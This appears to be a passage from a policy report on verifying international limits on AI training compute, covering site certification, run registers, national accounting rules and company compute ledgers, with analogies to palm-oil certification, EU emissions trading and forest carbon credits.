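The RSPO has started to add a "jurisdictional approach", which would certify all the palm oil produced in a district, state or country. Many small farmers can't afford their own audit, and buyers who want certified oil may drop them. Certifying mills individually also does little to stop forest clearing on the land between them.

Growers cannot remove some obstacles themselves. Carlson and colleagues note that Indonesian rules require a company to use all the arable land it has leased, including forest. A company that wants to protect forest may therefore have to give that part of the lease back, and somebody else can then clear it. A government can change the zoning or the lease terms.

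Under the jurisdictional approach, a body that includes the local government, companies and growers would hold the certificate. It would map the land that must stay forest, help small farmers meet the standard and run its own checks. Outside auditors would test that system and visit a sample of growers, so the certificate would still depend partly on evidence from individual sites.

The Malaysian state of Sabah promised in 2015 that all its palm oil would be certified by 2025, and the Indonesian district of Seruyan and Ecuador also became pilots. None of the three appears to have completed certification, so there is no evidence yet on whether it reduces deforestation or leakage. Stigler and colleagues think that combining company pledges with agreements between companies and local officials may help with both, at least locally or regionally, but this effect has not been measured.

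A body of this kind would be most useful for smaller compute clusters. It could register universities and companies with a few hundred chips each, and outside auditors could check a random sample of them. It would need the power to inspect clusters that had not applied for certification, because a developer looking for uncertified chips would go to those first.

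## How site records can be added up to a national total

Even if every large cluster in a country had an accurate certificate, a developer could train a model with more compute than the per-site limit by splitting the run among several sites. Suppose an agreement allows each site to contribute at most 10^25 FLOP to a training run, and a developer wants to train a model with 4×10^25 FLOP. It could divide the run equally among five campuses, each of which would perform 8×10^24 FLOP and pass its inspection. A campus with 100,000 chips would need only 2.3 days to do its share.

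Lowering the limit per site would not solve this. At 10^24 FLOP, the developer would need 40 sites instead of five, but an honest company could no longer train a much smaller model at a single campus. A developer can also split a run over time. If auditors certify each month separately, one campus could perform 8×10^24 FLOP in each of five months.

### Training across distant sites

The simplest way to divide a run is for the five campuses to take turns, each sending its checkpoint to the next. This needs no new technology. The earlier estimate for transferring an 810-gigabyte checkpoint was 11 minutes, so the four transfers would add less than an hour to a run of 11.6 days.

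Training at several sites at once is harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging results over long distances. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centers, but its own fast network connected them. Developers with slower links can let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its updates. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with computers on three continents. The run showed that the method works over the ordinary internet, but by the usual estimate it took only about 6×10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the example limit.

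In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected further advances to let many data centers act as one, including groups with only about 5,000 chips each. They also expected developers to keep using a few large sites as long as large runs were legal, and to turn to highly distributed training only if they wanted to evade a ban. The fact that training is now concentrated is therefore weak evidence of how a violator would behave under an agreement.

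### One identifier for each run

An agreement can close this gap by applying the limit to the run and making every site report its part. Before training starts, the developer would register the run and receive an identifier. Each site would then report, under that identifier, the chip-hours and FLOP it supplied, the hash of the checkpoint it started from and the hash of the one it produced. The register adds up the parts:

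**compute of a run = sum of the compute reported for its identifier at every site, over its whole duration**

In the example, the five reports of 8×10^24 FLOP add up to 4×10^25 FLOP, which makes the violation obvious. Because no one could have seen it from a single campus's report, an operator who reported honestly should keep its certificate, and the penalty should fall on the developer.

A dishonest developer might register five identifiers for the same run. Matching the checkpoint hashes would expose this if the campuses take turns training, but less easily if they train together. Under the rule, any job that starts from existing weights would inherit their history.

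Checkpoint hashes also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, mainly to close this loophole. A register would need to link runs by their training data as well as their weights. How to account for such multi-stage work is an open question, according to the research agenda of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*.

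When each model's total includes upstream compute, adding the totals together can count the same work more than once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7×10^24 FLOP, then continues training one copy with another 2×10^24 and a second copy with another 5×10^24. The first copy's total is 9×10^24 FLOP, and the second's is 1.2×10^25, which is over the limit. These totals add up to 2.1×10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed only 1.4×10^25, because both totals include the base model's training. The national total therefore has to be added up from the work done at each site, which the register has to record separately from the model totals it compares with the limit.

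### Which country the compute belongs to

A national total also needs a rule for assigning each site's work to a country. American export controls have set limits by host country, operator and customer, but these limits have always applied to chips or computing capacity rather than FLOP performed.

The AI Diffusion Rule capped compute by host country, but its exceptions meant that a country's cap would not have shown how much compute the country had. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) that one company with national approval could obtain more than six times as much as the cap allowed for its whole country. The rule also had an exception for small orders, up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" per buyer each year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is roughly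 1,700 H100s, so fifty buyers could have imported 85,000 between them.

The same rule limited where in the world an approved operator could place its chips, which requires a clear definition of "operator". Mondaq notes that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips and control who logs in. If the landlord and the chip owner both report the same work, the register counts it twice.

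The export rule of November 2026, which formally abolished the Diffusion Rule and the programme for approving named data centers, bases its licence requirement on the customer. Before the rule, the treatment of Chinese companies that rented chips in third countries was unsettled, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a foreign data center will give companies with a Chinese parent more than 12 million units of processing performance. That limit is about 750 H100s, which would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one site or to several "linked data centers" that share computing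 resources or workloads.

The BIS remote-access rule is the closest existing law to adding up compute across sites, and lawyers have reached the same conclusion. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns operators that they may not be able to assess separate facilities in isolation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a licence may also be needed if another company uses the chips to train models for a Chinese customer. It is unclear whether two sites become linked if a customer moves a checkpoint between them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the rule excludes data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent compute in Virginia.

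The choice of rule can change a country's total considerably. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute it can use for frontier training. If that is right, and few foreign companies use chips in China, China's total would be about 25% higher under the developer rule than under the host rule. The estimate is rough, since ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third in April.

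### The Paris developer's run in four national accounts

If Malaysia, Brazil, the United States and France all use the same rule, the Paris developer's run appears exactly once:

| Rule | Malaysia | Brazil | United States | France | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | 7×10^24 | 5×10^24 | 0 | 0 | 1.2×10^25 |
| Operator's home state | 0 | 0 | 1.2×10^25 | 0 | 1.2×10^25 |
| Developer's home state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |

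If each country chooses its own rule, the same compute can be counted more than once. Malaysia and Brazil might count everything run on their territory, the United States everything its operators run abroad, and France everything its developers train. The four accounts would then add up to 3.6×10^25 FLOP for a run that used 1.2×10^25.

Other combinations of counting rules leave work out. Suppose Malaysia excludes foreign customers because it expects their home governments to count them, while France and the United States count only work on their own territory. The 7×10^24 FLOP performed in Malaysia would then appear in no national account. The accounts would show only Brazil's 5×10^24 FLOP, so the run would appear to be half the permitted size.

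Countries outside the agreement leave gaps in the total even if all members use the same rule. If Brazil stays out, the total under the host rule omits 5×10^24 FLOP. The developer rule omits the whole run if France stays out, even though inspectors may have watched most of it in Malaysia. Daley therefore expects a working agreement between the United States and China to need help from other states that host chips, cloud services and distributed training.

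Each rule has a different practical weakness:

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | The government can enter the site and count the chips | It answers for models that foreign companies own and take away |
| Operator's home state | One company can report on many sites | The operator may not know what its customers compute |
| Developer's home state | The total includes work the developer does abroad | The developer can use a subsidiary, a partner or an undisclosed rental |

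The host rule seems best for national totals, because it counts chips that inspectors can find and compare with import records. Malaysia has apparently begun to collect some of the necessary data. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Each site report should still name the operator and the developer, so that other governments can see what their companies do abroad. The choice of rule would not affect the limit on a run, because the register adds up the run's parts wherever they took place.

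### What a company's ledger can show

A different approach is to start with the developer's own accounts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each frontier AI company keep a single database of all the compute it uses. They call the resulting reports verified compute allocation disclosures. The proposal dates from 17 November 2026 and works in four steps:

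1. **Log.** Every job gets an entry with its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. Research jobs also list their owner, code and datasets, and any further jobs that they started. Jobs that run a model list the model, the user's account and the number of tokens.
2. **Classify.** The company converts different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and the company estimates how much compute was idle.
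3. **Disclose.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes how it divided its compute. It also publishes its method, an estimated error rate, unresolved discrepancies and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
4. **Verify.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research to improve capabilities and 19% on serving customers, and leaves 7% idle. The purpose is to slow capabilities research by moving compute to other work. On their blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

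The best argument for using a ledger in a compute agreement is that it covers every site a company uses. The Paris developer's ledger would show both parts of its run, whereas inspectors in Malaysia would see only the first. Because each job's record links to the jobs it started, an auditor could trace a run from the experiments that prepared it to the finished model. The ledger also distinguishes computing for research from computing for customers, which a power meter can't do. Companies could start logging without waiting for a treaty or new hardware. If a false disclosure brought legal liability, executives and directors would have reason to check the figures themselves.

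Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that almost any rule short of switching the chips off depends on this information. Even a rule that never mentions compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally, fails if the company can break it on chips that nobody monitors. Unmonitored chips are also the ledger's main vulnerability, because an auditor can test every entry and still miss a data center the company never listed.

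Dean and Larsen do not think their basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry most that companies could defeat it with work done on outside compute or capabilities research labelled as something harmless, neither of which requires an outright lie. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of an AI company that pays another firm to generate training data, so that the compute appears in the other firm's accounts. The paper suggests that companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. To check such promises, auditors would need almost as much access as a privileged employee has.

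Dean and Larsen argue that, with further safeguards, the error could stay at about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. This is their estimate for a proposed system, and no field test has confirmed it. An error of this size may be tolerable for their purpose. If it means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research would be using at most 21%.

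Six per cent is much too large to enforce a limit on single runs. A company with a million H100-equivalents, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, performs about 4.8×10^26 FLOP in two weeks. Six per cent of that is 2.9×10^25 FLOP, enough for almost three forbidden runs of 10^25 FLOP per disclosure.

The national total also depends on the unit used. The Paris developer's run takes about 8.3 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. If better software raised utilisation to 50%, the same hours would yield 1.5×10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2×10^25. Published percentages cannot be added across companies, so calculating a national total would require the underlying GPU-hours and the evidence for converting them to FLOP.

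A site record can fill several of the ledger's gaps:

| Question | Company ledger | Site record |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute did a run use at all its sites? | Shows it, if the ledger is complete | Shows only this site's part |
| What was the work for? | Classifies it, with some room for error | Often cannot tell research from other work |
| Did the developer leave out this site? | Cannot show it | Shows the developer as a customer |
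| What did the site's other customers compute? | Leaves them out | Covers every customer |
| Are the chips really there? | Relies on the company's data | Inspectors can count them |

Auditors can check the developer's records against the campus operator's, as in double-entry bookkeeping. For its work in Malaysia, the Paris developer should report about 4.9 million GPU-hours, and the campus should report the same number for that customer. If the campus reports six million, auditors need an explanation for the extra 1.1 million GPU-hours, or about 1.6×10^24 FLOP. This check works less well if one company is both developer and operator, since it writes both records and can make them agree.

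### How errors add

Suppose a country has five campuses, each of which reports 10^26 FLOP a month with a typical error of 6%, or 6×10^24 FLOP. Together they report 5×10^26. If their errors are independent, some sites will report too much and others too little, and the errors partly cancel. Statisticians then add the squares of the errors and take the square root:

**independent errors: √5 × 6×10^24 ≈ 1.3×10^25 FLOP**

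**errors in the same direction: 5 × 6×10^24 = 3×10^25 FLOP**

The error in the total is 2.7% if the five sites' errors are independent, but 6% if they all run in the same direction. It is safer to assume the latter. Five sites with the same model of power meter may all read low, and auditors who overestimate how long the chips spend waiting will understate compute at every site. Operators who cheat also have no reason to overreport.

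Even the smaller error is larger than the limit on a run, so a national total could look normal while one campus carried out a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP. Monitoring for longer makes this worse, because over twelve months independent errors would grow to about 4.6×10^25 FLOP and errors in the same direction to 3.6×10^26 FLOP, although the independent errors would be a smaller share of the year's total than of a month's.

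National totals are more useful for enforcing a national quota. If a country may use 5.2×10^26 FLOP a month and reports 5×10^26, it appears to comply, but if the errors run in the same direction, the true figure could be 5.3×10^26. The agreement therefore has to specify in advance whether the upper or lower estimate counts against the quota. Using the upper estimate gives states a reason to install better meters, while using the lower one gives an advantage to states with poor meters.

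A compute total also would not reveal a modest number of missing chips. The 15,000 chips in the earlier chip balance example perform about 1.6×10^25 FLOP a month, which is roughly the size of the error from five declared campuses. Verifiers should therefore compare chip counts before they compare compute totals.

### Chimneys in the EU emissions trading system

The European Union has combined site records with national accounts since 2005. Its emissions trading system covers roughly 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions, including those from power stations, steelworks and other large installations. Each installation needs a permit and an approved plan for measuring its emissions. Every year the operator submits a report that an accredited verifier has checked, then gives up one allowance for each tonne emitted. The operator normally chooses and pays the verifier, the same arrangement that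 worked badly in Gujarat, but a national authority can reject the report.

Three of the system's rules would be useful for compute. The first is that larger sites have to be more accurate. A verifier treats an error of 5% as material at most installations, but the threshold is 2% at those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. Even errors of 2%, if they were all in the same direction at five campuses that each performed 10^26 FLOP a month, would put the national total off by 10^25 FLOP a month.

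If an operator submits no acceptable report, the authority makes its own conservative estimate, so the operator can't gain by withholding data. The system assigns a power station's emissions to the country where the station stands, whoever owns it, while each airline and shipping company answers to one national authority. The system counts half the emissions from voyages between an EU port and a port elsewhere, leaving the other half for the country at the other end.

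EU governments also compile national inventories for the United Nations, which include cars, farms and other sources outside the trading system. They have to report whether these inventories are consistent with the installations' figures. They also check the inventories by calculating emissions from the country's fuel supply, which is production plus imports, minus exports and changes in stocks. If the result differs by more than 2% from the figure based on fuel use, they normally have to explain why. A chip balance would provide the same kind of check on a national compute total.

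Site records can also correct governments' estimates. Governments set the first limits in the EU's emissions trading system without reliable figures for each plant. When the EU published the first verified reports in 2006, they showed that installations had emitted a few per cent less than their allowances permitted, and the price of an allowance roughly halved within days.

Only the total matters for carbon dioxide, as with tonnes of palm oil, so the trading system has nothing like a run identifier. A compute register would have to add one to everything the EU collects.

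### Forest credits that did not match the national account

Forest carbon projects are an example of site claims that developed separately from national accounts. A project protects an area of forest and estimates how much would have been lost without the project. It then sells credits for the difference between this baseline and the actual loss.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) tested the baselines of 26 forest conservation projects in six countries by comparing each project with a weighted combination of similar unprotected areas. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. For the 18 projects with enough data, the researchers estimated that only about 6% of the 89 million credits expected by 2020 represented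 real reductions. Verra, whose standard the projects used, disputed the choice of comparison areas, and some other scientists also criticised the method.

Even honest projects can claim savings that add up to more than the fall in national forest loss. Suppose ten projects each claim to have saved 2,000 hectares in a year, while the country's total loss falls from 100,000 hectares to 95,000. The projects claim 20,000 hectares between them, but national loss fell by only 5,000. The site records alone cannot show whether the gap arose because some clearing moved elsewhere, some baselines were too high, or farmers cleared more land for unrelated reasons.

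The main remedy is "nesting", which starts from the national account. The government or a standards body estimates the expected loss for the whole country or region and divides it among smaller areas according to their risk. Projects then can't collectively claim more than the country was likely to lose. Verra adopted a similar method in late 2023. The Paris climate agreement also prohibits double counting when a country sells a reduction abroad. A country that cuts emissions by ten million tonnes and sells two million of those can count only eight million towards its own target.

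States could use the same kind of entry if they wanted to count the Paris developer's work as France's. Malaysia would subtract 7×10^24 FLOP from its account only after France had added that amount to its own.

A compute agreement can avoid the baseline problem if its records cover only what the chips did. It should not give a site credit for a large run that the site says it chose not to carry out, because nobody can measure that. A national account would still need independent data, because if officials only add up the reports of certified sites, the total will always match those reports, however many chips are missing.

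### From the site record to the national finding

A workable procedure would keep the finding about each run separate from the finding about each country:

1. **Registration.** The developer registers a run and receives an identifier before any site begins work.
2. **Site record.** At the end of each month, every site reports its chips, idle time and compute for each identifier, with the operator and developer responsible.
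3. **Site audit.** Auditors test a random sample of the entries and state the likely error. A certificate covers this record and nothing beyond it.
4. **Matching.** The register compares each site's figures with the ledgers of the developers that used it.
5. **Run total.** The register adds up each run, including the history of the weights it started from, and compares the sum with the limit.
6. **National total.** The register adds up the sites in each country by the host rule and gives a range that allows for errors in the same direction.
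7. **National check.** A separate team compares the chips at declared sites with the chip balance and the results of the search for undeclared sites.
8. **Finding.** The international body states whether the records agree, which sites and cluster sizes it covered, and what remains unexplained.

The order matters because a later step can show that certified records are incomplete without showing that they are false. The agreement should name in advance who acts on each kind of disagreement:

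| Disagreement | Who acts first | What applies in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A site and a developer report different amounts | The two auditors, who examine the same jobs together | The register uses the higher figure |
| A run's parts exceed the limit | The developer's home state, which orders it to stop | Every host state tells its sites to refuse further work on the run |
| Two countries claim the same work, or neither does | The international register, under the agreed host rule | The work stays in the host state's account |
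| The chip balance shows more chips than inspectors have found | The host state, which has to locate them or prove their destruction | Site certificates stand, but the country gets no finding of compliance |

Suppose inspectors have certified all ten Malaysian campuses, but the balance shows 15,000 more chips than the campuses contain. The Malaysian government would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to produce the missing chips or evidence of what happened to them. If it could not, the international body would request visits to suspected sites and tell the chip suppliers about the shortfall, and the suppliers would stop new deliveries. The ten operators could keep serving their existing customers unless inspectors found that one of them was involved.

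The international body would report that 15,000 chips are missing and state how confident it is in the count. Member governments, not the body, should then decide what to do about Malaysia, including whether to impose heavier penalties. No member, including one whose own chips are missing, should be able to veto the technical finding.
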